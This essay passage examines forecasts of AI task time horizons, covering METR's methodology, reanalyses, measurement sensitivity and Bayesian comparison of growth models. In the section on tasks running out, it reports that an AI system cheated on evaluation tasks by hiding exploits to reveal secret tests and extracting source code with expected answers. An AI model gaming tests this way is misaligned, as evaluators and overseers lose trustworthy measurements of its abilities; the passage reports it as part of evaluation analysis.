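But the forecaster still needs a scale to predict the date. At 131 days per doubling, a straight line through the logarithms of the hours takes 16 months after Claude Opus 4.6 to reach 167 hours. A straight line through the hours themselves, drawn from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, takes about 38 years. Rank alone gives no date, because it shows only that each record-holder beat the last one. Counting new records doesn't give a speed either, because a company can raise the count by releasing a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one.

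The case for using a logarithmic scale is that METR's data points have stayed close to a straight line on it. A forecaster can extend that line without believing that capability is "really" exponential. But the trend comes from a particular set of tasks, and it could fail if the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is changes for longer tasks.

### A flat stretch in the scale

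METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They wrote

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes humans time t, α is the ability of the AI system, and β is a slope shared by all systems. METR's version has log₂ t in place of f(log₂ t), and gives each system its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any smooth rising curve, known as a monotone spline, and used the same one for every system. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI.

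They found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was not much harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less new ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the bend wasn't just a fit to noise, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their method was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of those the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For individual systems, though, the improvement was usually too small to distinguish from chance.

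A flat stretch in the relationship between difficulty and human time can make progress appear to change speed. Suppose each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds one unit of difficulty, except that the step from 3 to 30 minutes adds only a quarter of a unit. If AI ability rises steadily by half a unit a year, the time horizon takes two years to go from 0.3 to 3 minutes, six months to go from 3 to 30 minutes, and another two years to reach 5 hours. A forecaster would see the horizon's growth rate quadruple and then fall back, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

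METR's published chart seems largely unaffected by this problem. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores α to compare them with METR's time horizons, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. Each system's results on all 228 tasks influence its estimate, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect. The flat stretch therefore probably doesn't explain why the measured doubling time has been shorter since 2024. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They point out that METR's method doesn't use release dates, so it can't have built the growth in.

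Their result complicates forecasts of a one-month horizon, however, because those forecasts are about task length, and METR's chart may track ability well but task length less accurately. No task in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite is longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that f stays straight beyond that point, and a method that assumes a straight line wouldn't detect a bend. Going from 30 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.5 doublings. If each of those required twice as much new ability as the doublings below 30 hours, the one-month horizon would arrive after about 27 months instead of 16. If f turned flat again, the horizon would reach one month in less than 16.

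### How sensitive are the estimates?

In March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons of individual AI systems under a range of reasonable assumptions. It reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to those assumptions as AI systems neared the end of the task suite. The largest source of uncertainty was which tasks the suite contains. METR's intervals already cover this uncertainty, and they often extend by a factor of two in each direction. If horizons double every 131 days, a factor of two moves a forecast date by more than four months.

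A few tasks can greatly change a system's measured horizon. Leaving out the tasks METR has published, about 15% of the suite, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other systems the change was 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a small group of machine-learning research tasks, and Opus 4.6 far outscored its predecessor on several of them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because the system generally does well on that type of task.

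The fitted curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted slope gentler, and a gentler slope reaches 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

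Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When no usable human time exists, 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. Correcting for likely overestimates among the longest tasks might lower the horizons of the strongest systems by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

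Errors of this size affect a trend over several years much less than one over a few months. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.6 months. If METR overstated only the Opus figure, and the true value is 30% lower, the doubling time becomes 4.9 months. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 six months later, the horizon doubled every 3.4 months with all tasks included. If we use the private-task figure for Opus 4.6 and leave GPT-5's unchanged, it doubled about every 6 months, so an apparent speed-up over half a year can depend on a handful of tasks.

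A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this distinction. It carried the uncertainty about human times through to the final estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about five months' progress at 131 days per doubling. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. This would make the recorded times for those tasks too short compared with the easier ones, which could change the doubling time as well.

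### When the tasks run out

The January 2026 revision increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to METR. METR (2026) already considered the enlarged suite nearly saturated in its February progress report. Once an AI system completes most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few remaining failures and on how far the fitted curve extends past the data.

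GPT-5.6 Sol made this worse by cheating. METR (2026) found that the system had hidden exploits in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task had extracted source code containing the expected answer. There were three ways to score such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
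| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. None of the scoring rules is obviously right, because a system that cheats may have been unable to do the task properly or may have found a quicker way to pass. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often AI systems cheat.

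METR didn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems. That was sensible for a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't count the judgement as new evidence that the trend has continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

Kinniment and colleagues report in the title of METR's November 2026 update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update's longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable systems, but whether they extend the old scale or distort it depends on how their difficulty rises with the time humans need to complete them. Some of the new tasks hardly fit the scale. For example, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America its staff considered none of them useful, which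 leaves no trend to extrapolate for that task.

### Do several measures agree?

The best argument for trusting the measures is that they give similar results despite their different designs. The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon rise together, and both appear to have sped up in 2024. METR also found exponential trends in other domains, though the lengths of the horizons differed greatly. Unrelated flaws in the two measures would be unlikely to make both appear to speed up at the same time.

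Lewis answers that the measures may share the same flaws. About a quarter of METR's tasks are short "atomic" software actions, and most of the rest are longer, multi-step tasks. Because errors compound over many steps, a small gain in reliability raises success rates much more on the longer tasks. The trend in METR's scores steepens at about the point where AI systems had mastered the short actions and began to improve on the longer tasks. Steady progress could therefore look like acceleration as systems moved from the short actions to the longer tasks.

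The ECI may have a similar break between older and newer tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began training AI systems to reason at length. Lewis found that these benchmarks separate AI systems about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Both measures might therefore have changed slope in 2024 because both had started to score reasoning systems on reasoning tests.

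He calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. One comparison by Epoch does fit the explanation, since the acceleration appeared in a mathematics-only version of the index and in Epoch's own estimate of time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark that stayed the same throughout. But one benchmark is a weak control, and reasoning systems may really have improved faster at what the new tests measure. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is good evidence that newer AI systems are better, because the measures only have to rank the systems correctly to show this. It is weaker evidence that progress sped up in 2024.

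The agreement also has limits outside software. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found little correlation in video understanding between how long a task takes humans and whether AI systems succeed at it. They cite a similar result by Matthias Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of labour-market tasks. A horizon in hours describes very little about an AI system's capability when human time doesn't predict which tasks the system will find difficult.

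METR's estimate that Anthropic's systems have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 has the same problem. The estimate holds only if a point near the top of the company's index represents as much progress as a point lower down. If the recent points represented only about half as much, the acceleration would disappear. METR had other evidence, including internal data on training and interviews with staff, and gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up on well-defined tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, since it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't weigh most of the evidence because Anthropic removed much of it from the published report.

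No single set of tasks stays informative for long enough to compare old and new AI systems over more than a few years, so any longer trend has to combine different tests. If the trend bends, the forecaster has to check whether the bend falls where one test replaces another.

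## What can Bayesian comparison of growth models establish?

A forecaster who trusts the measurements still faces several growth models that fit them about equally well but give very different dates. Instead of choosing one, the forecaster can use Bayesian comparison to give each model a probability, update the probabilities with the data, and average the forecasts using the updated probabilities as weights.

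An averaged forecast includes some of the uncertainty about the form of the curve, which the usual error bands leave out. How much it includes depends on decisions the forecaster makes before the calculation.

### From prior to posterior

The forecaster first lists the growth models and gives each one a prior probability, which expresses how likely it seemed before the data came in. Each growth model also has parameters, such as the doubling time, and these need priors of their own, which are distributions over the values they might take. The next step is to work out how probable each growth model made the data. The answer differs from one parameter value to the next, so the forecaster averages it over the prior:

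p(data | M) = ∫ p(data | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Here M is the growth model and θ stands for its parameters. Statisticians call the result the marginal likelihood, and the ratio of two marginal likelihoods is a Bayes factor. Bayes' theorem then gives

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

If an exponential and an S-curve seemed equally likely at first, and the Bayes factor is 4 in favour of the exponential, its posterior probability is 80%. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, suggest rough labels for Bayes factors. A factor of 1 to 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong, and above 150 is very strong.

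Ordinary curve fitting uses only the best parameter values, so adding a parameter to a curve never makes the fit worse, and the fit alone never counts against flexibility. Bayesian comparison can penalise flexibility because it averages the likelihood of the data over each model's prior. Suppose that one growth model implies between 2 and 4 doublings next year, all equally likely, and another implies between 0 and 10, also equally likely. If the horizon doubles three times, the first model assigns that outcome a probability density of 1/2 and the second assigns it 1/10, so the Bayes factor is 5 in favour of the first. The second model does worse because it spreads the same total probability over a wider range of outcomes. Six doublings, however, would have ruled out the first model.

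The marginal likelihood is also a kind of forecasting record. The probability of a whole series is the probability of the first point, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, so its logarithm is a sum of scores for one-step-ahead forecasts. Kass and Raftery point out that a Bayes factor can be read as a measure of how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, even if neither is true. For frontier AI systems, though, each of these forecasts reaches only to the next release, which is often only months away.

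### How the prior can decide the result

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether growth in the time horizon is accelerating, and writes

log₂ h = a + bt + ct²/2

with t in years. The pace at t = 0 is b doublings a year, and c is the amount by which the pace rises each year. Under the straight line, c is zero. The fit gives c = 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. If the horizon now doubles 2.8 times a year, or every 131 days, that acceleration would shorten the doubling time to 122 days after a year.

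The accelerating growth model needs a prior for c, and a common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s. If the two growth models treat a and b alike, the Bayes factor for the straight line is

B = √((s² + 0.01)/0.01) · exp(−0.02·s²/(0.01(s² + 0.01)))

The square root penalizes the accelerating growth model for spreading its prior over many values of c, and this penalty grows without limit as the prior widens. The exponential term favors the model for fitting better, but only up to a limit. Because the estimate is only two standard errors from zero, the term never falls below e⁻², or 0.135.

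| Prior width s | Doubling time after a year if c = s | Bayes factor for the straight line | Probability of the straight line, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 122 days | 0.45 | 31% |
| 2 | 76 days | 2.7 | 73% |
| 20 | 16 days | 27 | 96% |

The estimate is the same in every row, but it slightly favours acceleration in the first and is strong evidence against it in the last. The switch comes at a prior width of about 0.7. A forecaster might choose s = 20 to keep an open mind, but the straight line then wins because the prior puts 92% of its probability on absurdly large values of c, at least ten times the size of the estimate in either direction.

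Across all prior widths, the factor in favour of acceleration is largest at s = 0.17, where it is only 2.2. Even a prior that put all its probability on 0.2, which nobody could have justified beforehand, would give only 7.4. An estimate two standard errors from zero is therefore never strong evidence of acceleration.

A conventional significance test would still reject the straight line at the 5% level. This kind of conflict is known as Lindley's paradox, after the statistician Dennis Lindley, who drew attention to it in 1957. More data can make the conflict worse. Suppose new measurements reduced the standard error to 0.01 and the estimate to 0.02, which is still two standard errors from zero. With s = 2, the Bayes factor for the straight line would rise from 2.7 to 27, because an estimate of 0.02 is a little surprising if c is zero but much more surprising if c was likely to be around 2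 in size, whether positive or negative.

Kass and Raftery credit Maurice Bartlett with showing that a very wide prior, chosen to be uninformative, forces the Bayes factor to favour the simpler hypothesis. They explain that people used to estimating parameters may not expect this, because the prior's influence on an estimate fades as data accumulate. In the example, widening the prior from 2 to 20 leaves the estimate of c at 0.20, so the accelerating curve stays the same, but the odds in its favour fall to a tenth of what they were.

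The centre and shape of the prior matter too. A normal prior centred on zero puts half its probability on growth that slows down. If the forecaster expects acceleration because AI systems speed up AI research, a prior that covers only positive values of c is more appropriate. This prior would roughly halve the Bayes factors for the straight line, to 0.23, 1.4 and 14.

### Finding a reasonable width

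Bayesians usually reply that a prior should express real information. Kass and Raftery give an example from genetics in which researchers wanted to know whether two mutation rates were equal in one strain of bacteria. They had data on 12 other strains, so the spread of the differences among those strains could serve as the prior for the thirteenth. The Bayes factor was about 15 in favour of no difference.

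An AI forecaster could do the same with the cost records of other technologies, but would have to decide how to apply them to AI. The cost of DNA sequencing halved about 0.6 times a year from 2002 to 2007 and about 2.5 times a year over the next four years, so the rate rose by roughly 0.4 halvings a year, each year. If s is 0.4 for AI as well, the Bayes factor is 0.6, slightly in favour of acceleration. But time horizons grow much faster than sequencing costs were falling before 2007, so perhaps the acceleration should be scaled up in proportion. Then s is about 1.9, and the Bayes factor is about 2.5 in favour of the straight line. Records from dozens of technologies would give a better prior than one extreme case, but the forecaster would still have to decide how to scale them.

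A forecaster can also use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which needs no explicit prior. It approximates the Bayes factor here as √n · e⁻², where n is the number of data points. That is 0.45 for 11 AI systems and 1.35 for 100. According to Kass and Raftery, the formula corresponds to a prior with about as much information as one observation. A forecaster who uses the BIC therefore still accepts a particular prior width without choosing it.

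The forecaster can also fit the whole accelerating family and report c, instead of choosing between the two growth models. The straight line is the member of that family with c exactly zero, and hardly anyone believes c is exactly zero. The estimate of c is 0.16 with the narrowest prior and 0.20 with the other two. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, would ideally replace separate models with a larger family that contains them all, though they note that building one can take a lot of work.

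The larger family is the better choice for disputes like this one, where the data give a usable estimate. It helps less when the choice is between an exponential and an S-curve. An exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so one family can contain both, but early data barely constrain the ceiling. The forecast would depend on the prior for the ceiling, whether that prior was wide or narrow.

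### The averaged forecast

Once the growth models have weights, the averaged forecast is simple to compute. If growth model k has posterior probability wₖ and predicts a value with mean mₖ and variance vₖ, then

mean: m̄ = Σ wₖmₖ

variance: Σ wₖvₖ + Σ wₖ(mₖ − m̄)²

The first sum in the variance is the uncertainty within the growth models, which comes from noise and imprecisely estimated parameters. The second is the uncertainty between the models, which is large when models with substantial weights make different forecasts. A forecaster who uses only one model leaves out the second sum.

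Kass and Raftery show how much the choice of formula can matter, using data on 441 Irish schoolchildren. They compared the odds of finishing school at academic and vocational schools for pupils of high ability and social class. Two standard formulas fitted the data about equally well, with a Bayes factor of only 3.7 between them. One gave odds 23 times higher at academic schools, and the other 91 times higher. The 95% interval for this ratio was 10 to 52 under the first formula alone, but 13 to 314 when the two were averaged.

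In the acceleration example, if both growth models agree on the present horizon and pace, the straight line predicts 14 more doublings over the next five years, with a standard error of 1.5. The accelerating curve predicts 12.5c doublings more than the line, and uncertainty about c adds to the variance of its forecast.

| Prior width s | Weight on acceleration | Averaged forecast, in doublings | Variance within | Variance between | Standard error |
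|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 15.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 27% | 14.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4% | 14.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The widest prior for c gives the narrowest forecast because it almost removes acceleration from the average, along with most of the uncertainty about acceleration. A narrow averaged forecast is therefore not evidence that the data determine which growth model is right.

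The gap between the two curves is only 0.1 doublings after one year but 2.5 after five. The square of this gap, which determines the variance between growth models, grows 625-fold between year one and year five.

### When the true process is not on the list

Posterior probabilities always add up to 100% across the growth models that the forecaster listed. A figure of 96% for the straight line means 96% on the assumption that either the straight line or this particular accelerating curve is true. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced terms for the possible situations, which Yao and colleagues adopt. In the closed case, the true process is on the list, though nobody knows which entry it is. In the open case, the forecaster knows that it isn't on the list and can't write it down. (They also define an intermediate case, in which the forecaster has a fuller description of the process but uses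 simpler ones for convenience.)

AI progress is an open case because a time horizon depends on chip supply, research, company decisions and the choice of test tasks, and no three-parameter curve describes all of these exactly. With enough data, Bayesian averaging in an open case puts all its weight on the candidate closest to the true process in its predictions of data like those already seen, but that candidate may still predict the future poorly.

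Kass and Raftery describe a case from Houston, where high ozone levels seemed to become rarer between 1974 and 1986. They compared three models: no change, a gradual decline and an abrupt drop. The Bayes factor for the abrupt drop was 135 against the gradual decline but only 2.75 against no change. Later analysis suggested that the air might not have changed at all, because new measuring instruments could have produced fewer extreme readings. The comparison had detected a real change in the data, but none of the models allowed for a change in instruments. AI forecasters could similarly mistake a change in measurement for a change in capability growth if the trend in a capability index bends when new benchmarks are added.

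The choice of models to compare also affects the weights. A forecaster might start by giving an exponential, a superexponential curve and an S-curve a prior probability of one third each. If the forecaster then adds a second kind of S-curve and gives all four models equal priors, the total prior for S-curves rises from a third to a half without any new evidence. The forecaster can prevent this by dividing the prior among families of curves first, and then among the models in each family.

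### Overconfident weights

In an open case, the weights can also become far too extreme. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this because Bayesian methods kept assigning probabilities near 100% to evolutionary trees, including trees that contradicted each other. In their simplest example, a statistician tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or that it does so 60% of the time. Although both are equally wrong, after 1,000 tosses there is a 73% chance that one of them, determined by luck, has a posterior above 99%. After a million tosses, that chance is over 99%.

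If we change the 40% hypothesis to 42%, it becomes less wrong than its rival, and the evidence will eventually favor it. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still has a posterior above 99% in about 15% of cases. This problem doesn't arise when both hypotheses err in the same direction, as 40% and 42% do. It could easily arise in AI forecasting, where one model may predict growth that is too fast and the other growth that is too slow.

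A dozen time horizons may seem too few for this to matter, but a few points can produce extreme weights if the forecaster believes they are precise. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, calculated how much the logarithm of a Bayes factor varies between datasets from the same process. For linear regressions with a known amount of noise, its variance is at least

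(σ*²/σ²) × D/σ²

where σ* is the true standard deviation of the noise, σ is the value that the statistician assumes, and D is the sum of squared gaps between the two fitted curves. Suppose the curves differ by half a doubling at each of 12 points, so D is 3, and the noise is also half a doubling, roughly what METR's intervals imply when they extend by a factor of two in each direction. The logarithm of the Bayes factor then has a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so a typical fluctuation multiplies or divides the Bayes factor by about 30. If the forecaster assumes half as much noise as there really is, a typical fluctuation is a factor of about a million.

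Oelrich and colleagues also found the problem in published research. A well-known economics paper had compared nine versions of a set of equations for the US economy and given one version a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison each time. In 35% of the resamples, one version had a probability above 99%, but which version it was varied among five of the nine.

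AI forecasters can run the same check on their own data. If the winning growth model changes from one resample to the next, a 99% posterior probability for one model deserves little trust. Oelrich and colleagues cite work by Huggins and Miller, who average the posterior over the resamples. Two growth models that each win outright in half of the resamples would then get about 50% each.

More data won't necessarily lead a Bayesian comparison to the better model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which some points were noisier than others and analysed them with regressions that assumed equal noise. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted towards worse and more complicated regressions. METR's time-horizon estimates have this kind of uneven noise, since they are much less certain for the strongest AI systems.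 A forecaster should at least give each measurement its own error variance.

### Stacking and model checking

Yao and colleagues propose a different way to set the weights for open cases, called stacking. It asks which mixture of forecasts predicts best, not which candidate is true. The forecaster leaves out one data point at a time, predicts it with every growth model fitted to the others, and chooses the weights that maximise

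Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | the other data, Mₖ)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. In one simulation, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 3.4, and the candidates had whole-number means from 1 to 8. With enough data, Bayesian averaging put all its weight on the candidate with mean 3. Stacking kept a mixture and predicted better, except in very small samples. Adding copies of the candidate with mean 4 raised that candidate's weight under Bayesian averaging but had no effect on the stacked forecast.

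Stacking is a reasonable response to misspecification, but METR's series is short for this method. Yao and colleagues found their approximation poor with fewer than five data points per parameter. An accelerating curve with unknown noise has four parameters, so it would need data on at least 20 AI systems, and METR's January series had 11. Stacking also can't help if every growth model on the list is too slow, because it only changes how much weight each model gets.

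Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, object to comparing candidate models without checking whether any of them fits. To check a growth model, the forecaster can simulate many series of time horizons from it and see whether they resemble the real one. Suppose the five most recent AI systems all lie well above the fitted exponential, and fewer than one in fifty simulated series shows the same pattern. Then the exponential fits poorly, even if it has a posterior probability of 99% against an S-curve that fits even worse. The forecaster should revise the list of candidate models instead of reporting the 99%.

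Gelman and Shalizi argue that the usual philosophy of Bayesian inference leaves out a part of Bayesian practice, which is checking models against data and revising them. They are right that posterior probabilities can't replace these checks, because they only rank the candidate models against one another. But with a dozen noisy data points, a bad growth model will often pass the check. Passing is also evidence only about the period the data cover.

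### Does a good fit predict the future?

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to argue in 1994 that comparing curves can help us estimate their predictive accuracy. A curve's fit to its own data overstates how well it will predict new data, because fitting the parameters also fits some of the noise. The excess averages about one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, so subtracting one unit for each gives a fair estimate of accuracy. In the acceleration example, the extra parameter improves the fit by two units and adds a penalty of one, so Akaike's criterion favours acceleration for every value of s.

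Forster and Sober thought this explained the value of simplicity better than Bayesian reasoning did. They also argued that a straight line can't be more probable than a family of curves that includes it. Bayesians can answer that they compare the line with the other curves in the family, as in the example, where the prior gives no probability to c being exactly zero.

The new data in Akaike's theorem come from the same process and range as the old data. For AI, such data would come from testing more systems released in the years already covered. Forster himself made this point in a later paper, *Key Concepts in Model Selection* (2000). He argued that the standard methods, including Bayesian ones, deal mainly with errors in estimating parameters, while extrapolation to a different domain brings errors of another kind. He thought simplicity might help there too, but the standard methods don't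 show how much.

Forster's later point is the more important one for forecasting, as the Bayes factor shows. A counterpart of Goodman's "grue" is a horizon that doubles every 131 days until the end of 2027 and every 400 days after that. If the parameters have the same priors, this growth model gives every measurement up to the end of 2027 the same probability as a plain exponential does, so the Bayes factor between the two is exactly 1. The odds between the two models therefore stay at the forecaster's prior odds, however well the exponential fits and however many AI systems METR tests before 2028. Only information about the causes of the trend, or about how often other trends have broken, can justify one set of odds over another. Growth models that allow for a break at an unknown date build a judgement about these odds into the forecast.

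Cross-validation, which tests a curve on points left out of the fit, can miss the problem too. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, warn that leaving out single points makes forecasts look too accurate, because later observations help to predict earlier ones. If a forecaster leaves out GPT-5 but keeps the systems released before and after it, the test measures interpolation rather than forecasting. In their alternative, leave-future-out validation, the forecaster fits each candidate model only to data before a certain date, scores its predictions for later data, then moves the date forward and repeats. This is a systematic series of hindcasts, and the forecaster can also use the scores to set stacking weights.

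Leave-future-out validation also reduces the problem of wide priors. A marginal likelihood includes the forecasts for the first few points, which depend almost entirely on the prior, and a very wide prior makes those forecasts poor. The validation starts scoring only when there are enough data for a fit. But a short series allows few tests. With 11 AI systems and at least five in each fit, the forecaster can make six predictions one system ahead and only three predictions four systems ahead. None of these covers several years, and none tests what happens after the current regime ends.

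The evidence that averaging improves predictions has a similar gap. Kass and Raftery report that averaged predictions clearly beat those of any single candidate model on several datasets. In those tests, researchers split each dataset in two and used one part to predict the other. The results support averaging models rather than choosing one, but the tests did not include forecasts several years past the end of the data.

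### What the forecaster gains

Bayesian comparison makes the weights consistent with one another and with the stated assumptions. Two people who accept the same growth models, priors and noise must get the same posterior from the same data. If their posteriors differ, they can find the assumption responsible. *AI 2027* gave about 40% probability to a superexponential curve. Someone who starts with 40% on the accelerating growth model in the example ends with 60% if s is 0.2, 20% if s is 2, and 2% if s is 20. Two forecasters who end up at 60% and 20% may therefore agree about the data and the initial odds but disagree about how much acceleration was plausible in advance. They can use the history of other technologies to argue about that.

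The same calculation can show when new data are likely to distinguish c = 0 from c = 0.2. If c is 0.2 and each measured horizon has an error of half a doubling, a single new measurement after one year would typically shift the odds between the two values by only 2%, because their predictions are 0.1 doublings apart. After three years the predictions are 0.9 doublings apart, and one measurement would typically shift the odds by a factor of five. In practice this would take somewhat longer, because forecasters would refit the straight line as results came in, which could reduce the gap between the predictions.

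## Which growth models fit the AI data?

Several analysts have fitted rival growth models to AI data and compared them. They mostly agree that progress has been faster since 2024, but in their comparisons, models whose forecasts differ by years fit the data almost equally well.

### Four curves through METR's task results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, reanalyses METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. METR first estimates a horizon for each AI system and then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons. The post combines both steps in one Bayesian calculation. It uses the same equation that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores, but with a difficulty and a slope for each task instead of each benchmark. In this model, average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time,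 but a task can be harder or easier than its length suggests. The spread was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as difficult as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

Ability follows one of four curves over time, and each AI system can lie above or below the curve. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. Growth speeds up under a quadratic and can speed up or slow down under a power law. Under a saturating S-curve, ability levels off at a ceiling. The table shows when each curve reaches two time horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals.

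| Curve for ability | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

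The post links the 125-year threshold to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of fully automated coding. Its linear curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days, but reaches a one-month horizon more than a year later than the earlier worked example. The post probably counts a month as about 730 hours around the clock, not 167 working hours. The worked example also started from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, which would lie above the linear curve.

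The fitted power law accelerates, so the data don't support a slowdown under a power-law model. But the saturating curve fits about as well, and it flattens before the horizon reaches a month. An S-curve accelerates until its inflection point, so it can match a recent speed-up and still level off soon after the last measurement.

The author also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. METR's data hardly moved the posterior for that date from the prior, so someone who expected the singularity in 2028 and someone who expected it in 2040 would both have kept their views. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from theory. He argues that, except in the simplest equations, returns measured over a finite period can't show whether growth will become infinite.

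### What the score tests

The growth models were compared by their expected log predictive density, estimated from leave-one-out predictions as in stacking. This score sums the log probability a model gives to each omitted observation, so higher is better.

The best and worst of the four curves were about 6 points apart. These scores use curves already fitted to nearly all the data, whereas a Bayes factor includes forecasts made from the prior alone, so the gap is not the logarithm of a Bayes factor and doesn't imply odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1. The gap is also uncertain, because it sums many small differences that would change with another set of tasks. If there were 5,000 results, and the difference between two curves' scores on a single result had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the gap would be 0.1 × √5,000, or about 7, which is larger than the gap itself.

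All four curves also had the same Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities), 0.067.

Neither result shows that the four curves forecast new AI systems equally well. If the analyst leaves out GPT-5's result on one task, they can still estimate its ability from its results on all the other tasks, so the choice of curve hardly affects the prediction. The four curves could therefore score almost the same even if one were much better at predicting the next release. Testing that requires leave-future-out validation, which fits each curve to earlier systems and checks its predictions for later ones.

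This kind of score can distinguish between hypotheses when the data bear on them directly. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student who extended the reanalysis, used it to compare three distributions for how long people take on the same task. The Student t distribution scored 67 points better than the log-normal and 122 points better than the Weibull, which the post's author had suggested.

Korenblit also tried a line with one kink. The kink fit best in early 2024, where the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. Stacking gave the kinked line 64% of the weight and a straight line the rest, which Korenblit described as "a lean, not a clear win". The kinked line therefore predicted only a little better than the straight one, despite the nearly eightfold change in slope.

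A METR researcher commented on the post that the series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit all of it best. When the post's author added the older systems, the gap between the curves' scores shrank to about 3 points, which made the curves harder to tell apart. The longer series also had a visible kink that none of the smooth curves fit well, but the author hadn't tried a kinked line because the calculations took so long.

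### A dispute about the level

The post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Some tasks are much harder than their length suggests, which lowers the success rate on a randomly chosen task more than the easy ones raise it. METR researchers replied that their fitted curves already reflect this spread, because they use all the tasks of each length. The author then withdrew the claim that METR measures success only on typical tasks.

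Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian version and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post overstated the spread by mixing tasks that people had completed with tasks whose lengths were only estimates. In a March review of its assumptions, METR (2026) considered a correction that would lengthen 80% horizons by about 20%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

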